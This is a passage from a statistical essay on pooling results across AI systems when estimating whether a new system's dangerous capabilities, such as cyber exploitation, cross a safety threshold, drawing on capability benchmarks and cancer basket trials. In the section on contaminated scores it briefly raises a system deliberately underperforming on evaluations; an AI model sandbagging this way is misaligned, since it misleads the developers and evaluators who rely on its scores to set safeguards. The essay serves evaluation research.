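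The result for Opus 4.6 was weaker evidence against the trend than it looked. Anthropic released it two and a half months after its predecessor, so the old trend implied six to seven hours. METR's interval started at 5.3 hours, and its later corrections for noise brought the estimate below eight. A strong pull towards the trend might therefore have improved the estimate for Opus 4.6. But the forecast for the whole year was too low if The Information is right that GPT-6 Astra can finish a working week of human work.

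Borrowing can also make a system look more capable than it is. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans, and counts how often human evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. To save on evaluators, its developers built an automated judge and tuned a single threshold until the judge agreed with people about four earlier systems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports what happened when they applied the same judge to two newer ones:

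| System | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge was well calibrated for the earlier systems but overstated the success of the newer ones by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model alongside a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. To notice the flaw, a judge has to open the model in 3D software, which AI systems are still poor at operating. The judge still ranked the systems almost correctly (rank correlation 0.90). But an evaluator who relied on the calibration from earlier systems to decide whether a newer one had crossed a threshold would have raised a false alarm.

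General indices can mislead in the same direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

### New architectures and training methods

Exchangeability fails most obviously when developers change how they build or train a system. The best-known case is the first reasoning systems, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, against 12% for GPT-4o. Suppose an evaluator had tested o1 on 15 such problems and pooled the result with those of earlier systems, whose scores averaged 12% with a standard deviation of 10 points. o1's own score would have received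 a weight of 0.44, and the pooled estimate would have been 39%.

Donahue's regression of time horizons included only systems from the reasoning era. This is a sensible way to form a group, but it works only after the new method has produced several systems, and the evaluator of o1 had no other reasoning systems to group it with.

A new architecture can make some predictors less accurate without affecting others. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a *looped transformer*, which passes data through the same layers several times. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), no other system with as few active parameters (the numbers in the network used to process each piece of text) scores higher for intelligence. Repeating layers adds computation without adding parameters, so a regression of ability on parameter count, fitted to ordinary transformers,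 would probably have predicted too low a score. A regression on the system's results in other tests would have avoided this particular problem, because those results already reflect the extra computation.

### Strength in one domain

An index reduces a system's results to one number, so it can predict a dangerous capability only to the extent that abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines that extent using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between systems.

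The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general ability. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Systems scored high on it if they did well at operating computers and office tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems were all Claude systems and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

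The half of the variation that the first component leaves out is partly noise, so it overstates how uneven the systems are. But Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar systems, which probably makes systems look more alike than they are. Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that a long span of release dates also inflates some correlations, including those with METR's time horizons. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four axes of skill, partly because of Epoch's second component.

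Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which rise together only because customers want them all and developers work on each. Borrowing is much safer in the first case. In the second, a developer can invest in one ability and leave the rest alone, and if that ability were hacking, the public benchmarks would not show it. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software and its systems were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

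Such profiles do not last. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new system had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A statistical model fitted to data from older systems, where Claude was comparatively weak at mathematics, would have biased its estimate of Fable 5.2's mathematical ability downward.

Models with similar scores on a general index can perform very differently on particular tasks. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to ProPakistani. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the Center for AI Safety tested the ordinary GPT-5.5 instead of the Pro version and allowed it $50 a project, compared with $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens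 cost more.

The gap was as wide in the next generation. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The published percentages suggest a set of 240 projects, and at that size a 20-point difference is about five standard errors. If we plot log-odds against Epoch's index, a straight line through Fable 5 (15.8% at 161) and Fable 5.2 (41.3% at 174) predicts about 30% for Astra at 169, nine points more than it achieved. Adding developer to the regression would not have fully explained the gap, since Opus 5.5 is also an Anthropic system and did no better than Astra.

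Astra is strong in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5.1 had built a complete exploit in 54% of runs. If OpenAI scored ExploitBench the same way, the average of earlier systems would have been a poor guide to Astra's skill at writing exploits, and Astra's results on freelance projects would have been an even worse one.

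The relation between human time and difficulty that METR's method depends on does not hold for these projects either. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Systems took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional. Applying the slope from METR's software tasks to these projects would therefore mislead an evaluator.

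### Specialised training

A system can also be unusual because its developer trained it for one kind of work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for correct results, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that developers find the method harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

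The pooled estimate may then be too high or too low, depending on which results the evaluator borrows from. An evaluator who borrows from a general index will underrate the exploit skills of a system that has had extra training on exploits, because most benchmarks in the index do not test them. But an evaluator who uses programming results to judge how well a system can direct research will probably overrate that ability, because this kind of training has improved programming more than it has improved research direction.

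Even within cybersecurity, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer systems did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. These reversals don't show up in averages over a large suite. In a suite of 24 tasks, or a domain of eight, a few reversals could make the new system look weaker than the old ones or leave the prediction too high.

### Different elicitation and computing budgets

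Scores depend on how many tokens (the short pieces of text that an AI reads and writes) a system may use on each task. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the task length that the strongest systems solved 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a system needs for a task rises nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. About 8% of the cyber tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No system with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

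An evaluator who pools results from different budgets mistakes a change in the test for a difference between systems. Suppose the earlier systems averaged 30% with a low budget and would have averaged 40% with the new system's budget. The prediction for the new system is then ten points too low, and a pooled estimate that gives this prediction half the weight is five points too low.

Using the same low token limit for every system is fairer but does not solve the problem, because newer systems make better use of additional tokens. AISI estimates that, for systems released over the past year, the growth trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the lower limit, both the new system's score and the trend understate what a well-funded attacker could do, so pooling them narrows the interval but leaves the estimate too low.

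No single correction factor would fix this, because the gains differ so much between benchmarks. In AISI's full paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on five benchmarks with larger budgets than usual. Each system attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
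|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

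The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between systems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets there are already large. On AISI's 71 cyber tasks, all ten systems in a related experiment were still improving at 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who had concluded from SWE-Bench Pro that budgets hardly matter would have been badly wrong about hacking.

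FrontierMath also shows that earlier systems are a poor guide to how much a larger budget helps. The two oldest systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept gaining. Tests on the two oldest systems alone would have suggested that larger budgets had little benefit.

Other parts of the set-up have similar effects. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a system submit more than one answer raised its success rate by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not. Earlier results from a single submission are not comparable with results from either of these set-ups.

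### Contaminated and misleading scores

Suppose the solutions to six of the 24 tasks have leaked into a system's training data. The system solves those six from memory and 30% of the others by skill, so its average score is

(6 + 18 × 0.30) / 24 = 47.5%

Pooling with a group average of 30% gives 39%, which halves the error. Borrowing protects against a false alarm here, provided the earlier systems had not also seen the solutions.

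The effect reverses if the leak affects the public benchmarks behind a general index. The index then overstates the system's ability, and pooling raises an accurate score from private tasks. Outsiders can seldom tell which case applies because, as Epoch AI notes, they do not know what data the systems were trained on. For example, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is lower on private tasks alone, which could reflect contamination, although METR suspects chance.

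A system could also underperform on purpose, which would make its own score too low. If earlier systems had done the same, the group's average could be too low as well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged deliberate underperformance unlikely for GPT-5 after an automated review of its reasoning.

### The case for pooling anyway

Supporters of pooling can reply that a system's own score can also be wrong, and that nobody knows beforehand whether the new system is unusual. If the true rate is 60%, the unpooled score fails to exceed the 50% threshold 21% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, the unpooled score exceeds the threshold 11% of the time, compared with only 0.2% for the pooled estimate.

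When most systems are below the threshold, false alarms can outnumber true ones. Under the prior in the example, about 8% of systems score above 50% but only 2.3% have a true rate that high, so at least 70% of the alarms from unpooled scores would be false. After several false alarms, a developer might start to ignore later ones.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend pooling even when an evaluator tests only one system. In their experiments, analysing each system separately made the pooled estimates only slightly less accurate. But they pooled across topics and judged the methods by average error over all topics. Pooling can reduce that average while making the estimate worse for a topic in which the system is unusually strong, just as Clemente's estimate got worse while the estimates for the players as a group got better.

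Pooling is easier to justify with a covariate, a known characteristic that helps predict the success rate, such as release date or general ability. The success rates of systems from different years are not exchangeable, but their departures from the rates predicted by the covariate may be. The evaluator then only has to assume that nothing known about the new system gives reason to expect its departure to differ from those of the others.

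How well this works depends on the prediction. The next table covers the system with a true rate of 60% again, using the predictions from the earlier examples: the group's average, the trend by release date, and the general index. Here the spread is the standard deviation of true rates around the prediction, √A.

| Prediction | Spread | Distance from truth | Break-even distance | Average pooled estimate | Squared error ÷ that of plain score | Coverage |
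|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 30% | 10 points | 30 points | 17.3 points | 45% | 2.5 | 41% |
| Trend, 42% | 5 points | 18 points | 12.2 points | 46% | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| Index, 56% | 5 points | 4 points | 12.2 points | 57% | 0.14 | 99.7% |

The index works very well here because its prediction is nearly right. The trend is 12 points closer to the truth than the plain average, but its interval almost never contains the true rate. With a spread of 5 points, the evaluator gives the trend a weight of 0.8 and reports a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. A covariate therefore restores exchangeability only if it predicts the new system about as well as the old ones. If it improves the fit only for the old systems, it makes the evaluator more confident without good reason.

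These intervals are calculated as if the prediction's position were known. An evaluator who includes the error from extrapolating beyond the earlier systems gets a wider prior, which puts more weight on the new system's own results. This weakens the objection to pooling, but it also loses much of the precision that made pooling attractive.

A shared slope has worked for time horizons, which is some evidence that borrowed relationships can survive large changes in AI. Nguyen and Fithian analysed data on systems from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, a range that spans the arrival of reasoning systems. However, they used each system's results on some families of tasks to help fit its own curve. Their test therefore shows that borrowing helps once a system has attempted many of the tasks, but not how well results from the earlier systems would have predicted those of the last one.

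## Guarding against bad borrowing

Pooling cannot shorten intervals by much if each system's interval must still contain the true value 95% of the time. A result from 1961, cited in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, limits the average reduction to about 15% of the ordinary length. In the cyber example, the unpooled interval is 40 percentage points wide and could shrink to about 34. Plain shrinkage reduces it to 28, but the resulting intervals miss the true value too often for unusual systems.

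An evaluator therefore has to choose which systems to protect and how much precision to give up for them. Two results, the familiar 12 out of 24 and a surprising 18 out of 24, show how the options differ. Plain shrinkage turns 18 out of 24 into an estimate of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 52.5%, so a system that solved three quarters of the tasks ends up barely above the threshold.

### A term for what is new

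Sometimes the evaluator knows before testing that a system has a new architecture or training method. The model can then include a term for it. Let R be 1 for systems built the new way and 0 for the others:

θ_s = μ + g R_s + u_s, with u_s ~ N(0, A) and g ~ N(0, τ²)

Here g is the effect of the new method. If the system is the first of its kind, earlier results contain no information about g, and its variance simply adds to the between-system variance:

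w = (A + τ²) / (A + τ² + σ²)

If the new method could plausibly shift success rates by 20 points in either direction, then τ² = 0.04 and the weight on the system's own score rises from 0.50 to 0.83. A score of 12 out of 24 then gives an estimate of 47%, with an interval of 29% to 65%. For OpenAI's o1, the same allowance would have raised the pooled estimate in the mathematics example from 39% to 61%.

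Adding the term g removes most of the gain from pooling, which is appropriate when nobody knows what the new method does. The gain returns as the evaluator tests more systems of the new kind. Testing one on 24 tasks reduces the standard deviation of g from 20 points to 12, and testing three reduces it to 8. But eight earlier systems provide enough data for only one or two such terms, and the evaluator must choose τ by judgement until there are several systems of the new kind.

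### Priors that give way to a surprising score

Modelers can only add a term for a difference they know about. The next three remedies instead respond to the score itself. When the score is far from the group's average, they weaken, or at least cap, the pull toward that average.

With a normal prior, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. A *heavy-tailed* prior leaves more probability for extreme values. One choice is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 10 points:

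p(θ) ∝ [ 1 + ((θ − μ) / 0.10)² ]⁻²

With the t prior, a score of 18 out of 24 gives an estimate of 63%. But a score of 12 out of 24 gives 38%, slightly less than under the normal prior. The t prior pulls moderately unusual systems harder toward the mean because it has heavier tails, and therefore a narrower peak, than a normal curve with the same standard deviation. It also needs numerical integration, and eight systems provide very little information about how heavy the tails should be.

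The limit that Efron and Morris tried on baseball players is simpler. It caps the distance that an estimate may move from the system's own score at c standard errors:

shift = the smaller of (1 − w) |θ̂ − μ| and cσ

With c = 1, the cap is 10 points. A score of 12 out of 24 gives an estimate that moves the full 10 points, from 50% to 40%, and for a score of 18 out of 24 the cap stops the estimate at 65%. For a system very far from the group, the estimate has a bias of cσ and a variance of σ², so its expected squared error approaches 1 + c² times that of the plain score. With c = 1, the expected squared error can at most double. However, a capped estimate has no posterior distribution, so it doesn't give the probability that the system's capability exceeds a threshold.

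A *mixture prior* does give one. It allows for the possibility that the new system does not belong to the group at all:

p(θ) = (1 − ε) × N(μ, A) + ε × Uniform(0, 1)

With ε = 0.2, the evaluator puts 80% on the group prior and 20% on a uniform one. Bayes' theorem then updates these weights. If m₁ and m₀ are the probability densities that the two priors gave to the observed score, the new weight on the group is

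q = (1 − ε) m₁ / [ (1 − ε) m₁ + ε m₀ ]

For 12 out of 24, m₁ is 1.04 and m₀ is 1, so q is 0.81, almost the same as before the test. The estimate is the weighted average of what each prior would give:

0.81 × 0.40 + 0.19 × 0.50 = 42%

For 18 out of 24, m₁ is only 0.018. The group's weight drops to 0.07 and the estimate is about 73%.

| Tasks solved | Plain shrinkage | Weight left on the group | Mixture |
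|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34% | 91% | 34% |
| 12 | 40% | 81% | 42% |
| 14 | 44% | 60% | 50% |
| 16 | 48% | 28% | 61% |
| 18 | 52.5% | 7% | 73% |

These figures use normal curves. With Beta distributions in their place, the estimates for 12 and 18 are 43% and 71%.

The mixture changes the decision more than the estimate. With 12 successes out of 24, the interval widens from 26–54% to 27–62%, and the probability that the system is above the 50% threshold rises from 8% to 16%. With 18 successes, that probability rises from 64% to 97%.

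How much protection this gives depends on the system's true rate. The next table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the plain score's.

| True rate | Plain shrinkage | Limit of one standard error | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 4.25 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Both remedies give up a little accuracy for typical systems to avoid the worst errors for exceptional ones. But at a true rate of 60% they are still less accurate than the plain score, because a score near 60% could easily come from a lucky member of the group.

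Making the broad part of the mixture too wide gives an unusual system less protection, though an evaluator might do it out of caution. For example, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 on the log-odds scale spreads its probability over implausibly extreme rates and leaves little for 75%. After 18 successes out of 24, the group would then keep a weight of about a quarter instead of 7%.

### Discounting old results, and using several priors

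Earlier results may be less relevant for a known reason, such as weaker tools or a smaller token budget. A *power prior* discounts them by raising their likelihood L to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(θ) ∝ L(θ | earlier results)ᵃ × (starting prior)

For success counts, this is the same as multiplying the number of earlier tasks by a. Eight earlier systems with 24 tasks each give 192 results, 30% of them successes. With a = 1, these results far outweigh the new system's and the estimate is 32%. With a = 1/8, they count as 24 tasks and the estimate is again 40%.

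Different sources can have different powers. Suppose the four older systems averaged 25% and the four newer ones 35%. With powers of 0.05 for the older systems and 0.20 for the newer ones, the earlier results still count as 24 tasks in total, but their weighted average is now 33% and the estimate becomes 41.5%. However, a fixed power stays the same even when the new result is far from the earlier ones. At a = 1/8, a score of 18 out of 24 gives an estimate of 52.5%, the same as plain shrinkage.

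When experts can't agree on a prior, the evaluator can use a set of priors. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an assessor can enter ranges instead of single numbers. For example, the assessor might expect a success rate between 80% and 90%, and give that expectation the weight of 30 to 100 past observations. The method then reports the upper and lower limits of all the posteriors those ranges allow.

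A simple version for the cyber example takes a prior mean μ and a strength ν, measured in tasks:

estimate = (x + νμ) / (n + ν)

If μ can be anywhere from 30% (the group's average) to 56% (the prediction from the general index), and ν anywhere from 6 to 24, the estimate for 12 out of 24 ranges from 40% to 53%, and the probability of being above the threshold ranges from 8% to 66%. These ranges describe the disagreement accurately but are too wide to settle a decision. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that a system starts every task afresh, so their method does not suit a series of tasks in which the system carries over its memory.

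### Intervals that allow for odd distributions

The plain pooled interval relies on true rates following a normal curve. If they don't, its coverage can be too low even on average over the group. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* puts the worst-case average coverage of a 95% interval at 74%, when the weight on a system's own score is close to zero. In the cyber example, the worst case is 93% with 24 tasks and 88% with six.

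The robust interval keeps the pooled estimate and widens the margin:

wθ̂ + (1 − w)μ ± c × wσ

The multiplier c is the smallest that gives 95% average coverage for every distribution of true rates with variance A. In the example, c is 3.26, compared with 2.77 for the plain interval, which widens the interval for 12 out of 24 from 26–54% to 24–56%. In simulations with 100 members and normal errors, average coverage was at least 91.8% for the robust intervals but as low as 79.2% for the plain ones.

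This extra width is not enough for an exceptional system. If its true rate is 60%, coverage rises from 41% to only about 60%. The guarantee also depends on good estimates of the group's mean and spread, and the simulations used groups of 100 to 500 members, not eight. Robust intervals are therefore better suited to reporting on many topics at once. If the regression includes a characteristic such as a particular architecture, the average coverage holds separately for systems with and without it, provided their spread around the prediction is similar.

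| Remedy | 12 of 24 | 18 of 24 | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shrinkage | 40% | 52.5% | Nothing marks out the new system |
| Term for a new method | 47% | 67.5% | Something is known to be different before the test |
| Student's t prior | 38% | 63% | The earlier systems include a few outliers |
| Limit of one standard error | 40% | 65% | An estimate is needed but a probability is not |
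| Mixture, 80/20 | 42% | 73% | The system might be in a class of its own |
| Power prior, a = 1/16 | 43% | 60% | Old results came from weaker tools or budgets |
| Set of priors | 40–53% | 52.5–71% | Experts disagree about the prior |
| Robust interval | 40% (24–56%) | 52.5% (36–69%) | The results cover many systems or topics |

For a single new system near a threshold, the mixture is probably the best default, with a term for any difference the evaluator already knows about.

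### Error rates in cancer trials

Medical statisticians have argued about borrowing for longer than AI evaluators have. A *basket trial* gives one drug to patients with several kinds of cancer that share a mutation. Each cancer may have only a dozen or two patients, so statisticians are tempted to pool data across cancers. Each cancer corresponds to an AI system and each patient to a task. A patient responding to the drug corresponds to a system solving a task.

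Borrowing between tumour types can mislead, because tumours with the same mutation may respond differently to the same treatment. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) gives the example of the MyPathway study, in which the response to one pair of drugs differed greatly between tumour types with the same marker.

Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, found in simulations that the outcomes of small phase II trials contain too little information to determine how much to borrow. Supporters of hierarchical models had hoped the data would be enough. Freidlin and Korn thought simple pooling could still be useful where there was strong reason to expect similar responses across subgroups.

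Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, confirmed the problem by simulating trials with four groups of up to 30 patients. A response rate of 20% meant the drug was not worth pursuing, and the target was 35%. They set each method's cut-off so that it would wrongly pass 10% of groups if the drug worked in none of them, and simulated 5,000 trials for each combination of true response rates.

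| True response rates | What the figures show | No pooling | Hierarchical model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 35% | Each active group detected | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| One at 20%, three at 45% | Inactive group wrongly passed | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| Three at 15%, one at 35% | Lone active group detected | 72% | 41% | 67% |

The top row strongly supports pooling. The bottom row is closest to the problem of an exceptionally capable AI system. There, when only one group responded, the hierarchical model missed it 59% of the time, compared with 28% without pooling. The choice of prior on the spread didn't solve this. With a half-normal prior, the model still wrongly passed the lone inactive group 49% of the time and detected the lone active one only 53% of the time.

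More patients would not have solved it either, because the number of groups limits how well a model can estimate the spread between them, as Chu and Yuan point out.

Chu and Yuan's calibrated model does not estimate the spread in the usual way. It computes a chi-squared statistic T, which measures how much the groups' results differ, and sets the variance between groups to

exp(a + b ln T)

Researchers choose a and b by simulation before the trial, so that similar groups borrow strongly and dissimilar ones hardly at all. Fixing the values in advance also prevents researchers from adjusting the amount of borrowing to get the result they want. But a single odd group switches off borrowing for all the others. The method also does worse when the differences are moderate. With three groups at 30% and one at 20%, it wrongly passed the last group 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary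 hierarchical model.

### Letting each group stand apart

A less drastic solution is to let each group leave the pool by itself. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as the *exchangeability–nonexchangeability* model. For the log-odds θ_k of group k,

θ_k ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability π, and θ_k ~ N(m, v) otherwise

Every group in the pool, not just the newest, gets a mixture prior made of two distributions. The first is common to all the groups. The second is broad, and a group that draws from it shares no information with the others. In an AI evaluation, this prior would stop one odd predecessor from distorting the average and spread that the evaluator applies to the other models.

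Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, tested the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model on five groups of 13 patients, with response rates of 15% for inactive groups and 45% for active ones. They fixed π at one half, the usual choice when there is no good evidence about it. All methods had an error rate of 10% when no group was active. The hierarchical model's error rate rose to 17% with one active group and was between 22% and 42% with two to four. The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model's error rate was 12% with one active group and 16% with four. When all five groups were active, it detected 92% of them, compared with 88% for separate analyses.

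Such scenarios are chosen to be difficult, so Daniells and colleagues also ran 20,000 trials for each method with true rates drawn at random. Each group's rate was equally likely to fall between 0% and 15% or between 35% and 50%.

| Method | Inactive groups wrongly passed | Active groups detected | All five groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical model | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
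| Exchangeability–nonexchangeability | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

The mixture kept three quarters of the hierarchical model's gain in detection, with a third of its extra errors. It missed some odd groups because 13 patients seldom give clear evidence that a group is different. Daniells and colleagues got closer to the intended 10% error rate with a stricter rule, which analyses a group separately unless another group has exactly the same response rate. This rule reduced the worst error rate in their main scenarios from 16% to 11%, but it also reduced the detection rate with five active groups from 92% to 90%.

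### Borrowing from past trials

A new drug trial can also reuse data from patients who had the standard treatment in earlier trials. Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust prior for this in 2014. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the prior as giving a fixed weight to a uniform distribution and the rest to a prediction from the past trials. This is the same kind of mixture as the 80/20 one, and the weight on the uniform distribution represents the chance that the new trial conflicts with the old ones.

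*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* adds that Schmidli and colleagues combined the prior with an interim check. If the early results are consistent with past data, the trial recruits fewer new control patients. An AI evaluator could similarly prepare reserve tasks and use them only if the first 24 results conflict with the group's.

Nobody can know the right weight beforehand. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes a *tipping-point analysis*, which finds how much weight the borrowed evidence needs before the conclusion changes. Suppose a developer says that a system with 12 successes out of 24 has less than a 10% chance of being above the threshold. Under the mixture, this is true only if the group prior starts with at least 95% of the weight. A reader can then judge whether that much confidence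 in the earlier systems is reasonable.

Drug regulators are now setting out what they expect. In the United States, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarises draft guidance that covers borrowing from earlier trials and between populations in one trial. According to Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies should state their criteria for success, justify their priors, work out the error rates in advance and make their computations open to review. In Europe, the EMA asks in its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) what simulations a company should provide to show the risk of bias.

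Neither regulator can require a fixed error rate in every case and still get the benefits of borrowing. According to the American draft, as quoted in Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* (2026), the usual error-rate calibration "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows. The Historical Data SIG (2025), a group of statisticians who work on such methods, notes that the *average* error rate stays under control if the same prior is used to judge the design and to analyse the data. AI evaluators should be wary of that argument because it assumes the prior is right. The simulations should also include true rates that are unlikely under the prior, such as 60% in the cyber example.

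### Checking whether the new system fits

The most obvious check compares the new score with what the group predicts. If the system belongs to the group, its score has mean μ and variance A + σ², so

z = (θ̂ − μ) / √(A + σ²)

A value of z beyond ±1.96 is a conflict at the 5% level. For 12 successes out of 24, z is 0.20 / 0.141 = 1.41, which is not a conflict. A success rate above 57.7%, which here means 14 or more successes, would be.

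A system with a true rate of 60% scores below 57.7% 41% of the time under the normal approximation, or 35% of the time if we count whole tasks. The pooled interval always misses the true rate in these cases, because its upper end is 57.7% at a score of 57.7% and falls as the score falls.

The test is also weakest in small suites, where pooling has the most effect. It raises no alarm for the same system 76% of the time with six tasks, but only 5% of the time with 96. Passing it is therefore poor evidence that borrowing is safe in a small suite.

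A stricter test helps somewhat. If only unexpectedly high scores matter, the evaluator can set the limit at 48% and accept false alarms for one in ten ordinary systems. The test then misses the 60% system only 12% of the time, and a score of 12 out of 24 would raise the alarm. After an alarm, running more tasks is better than dropping the group altogether, if the budget allows it.

Some medical trial designs require evidence that borrowing is justified. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* studies a design that uses data from past patients only after a test has shown them to be equivalent to the new ones. Small task suites could rarely establish equivalence. Showing that a system is within 10 points of a 30% average, with 90% confidence limits, would take at least 57 tasks even if the system scored exactly 30%.

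### Testing the method on earlier systems

Evaluators can also check how well the model predicts each earlier system's score from the others. They leave out one earlier system, refit the model to the rest, predict the missing score, and repeat this for every earlier system. The refits also show whether the new system's estimate depends heavily on one predecessor.

Eight systems make this a weak test of coverage. If the 95% intervals contained the truth only 80% of the time, an evaluator would still have an even chance of seeing no more than one miss in eight. Leaving out one system at a time also makes the test too easy when several systems come from the same developer or use the same training method. Leaving out all the systems of one kind is better, because an evaluator who meets a new kind faces the same situation.

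When the evaluator leaves out a system from the middle of the series, the model can use both older and newer systems to predict it, but in a real evaluation no newer systems exist yet. *Date-ordered validation* reproduces this limit by fitting the model only to systems released before the one it predicts.

Suppose eight systems, in order of release, solved 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 of 24 tasks, and the evaluator predicts each system's score with a straight line.

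| System | Solved | Predicted from all the others | Predicted from earlier systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 6 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Sixth | 8 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Seventh | 11 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Eighth | 15 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

When the line is fitted to all the other systems, some predictions are too high and others too low, and across all eight systems they fall short by an average of only a quarter of a task. But the date-ordered predictions fall short by 0, 1, 2.3 and 3.9 tasks, which means progress is speeding up and the line will probably underestimate the ninth system by even more. The evaluator should then fit a curve or give the prediction a larger variance, so that the new system's own results count for more.

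The check works only if the newest systems are held out. An evaluator who has used their scores to choose the index, the shape of the trend or the value of ε has fitted the model to them, even without entering them into the software. The check also yields only four predictions to judge when there are eight systems, because fitting a line takes at least four. Each new evaluation can add another, provided the evaluator writes down the group's prediction before running the tasks.

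## From an estimate to a decision and a report

To decide whether a system needs stricter safeguards, a developer has to know how likely the system's success rate is to exceed the threshold. For 12 successes in 24 tasks, the probability is 50% without pooling, 8% with plain shrinkage and 16% with the mixture prior, which allows for the system being unlike its predecessors. Whether these differences affect the decision depends on how high the probability must be before the developer acts.

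### The cost rule

The developer can make two mistakes. A miss is a failure to act on a system that is above the threshold, and a false alarm is acting on one that is below it. If p is the probability that the system is above the threshold, the expected cost of doing nothing is p × (cost of a miss), and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Acting is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + R), where R = cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm

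If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the estimated probability is above 10%. It would therefore act on the unpooled or mixture estimate, but not on the plain pooled one. The choice between normal and Beta curves can also reverse the decision, because it moves the plain pooled estimate from 8% to 11%.

An evaluator who doesn't know R can report the ratio at which the decision changes, (1 − p) / p. This ratio is 1 without pooling, about 5 with the mixture and about 12 with plain shrinkage. Anyone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm would act on any of the three results, so they don't need to decide which prior is right.

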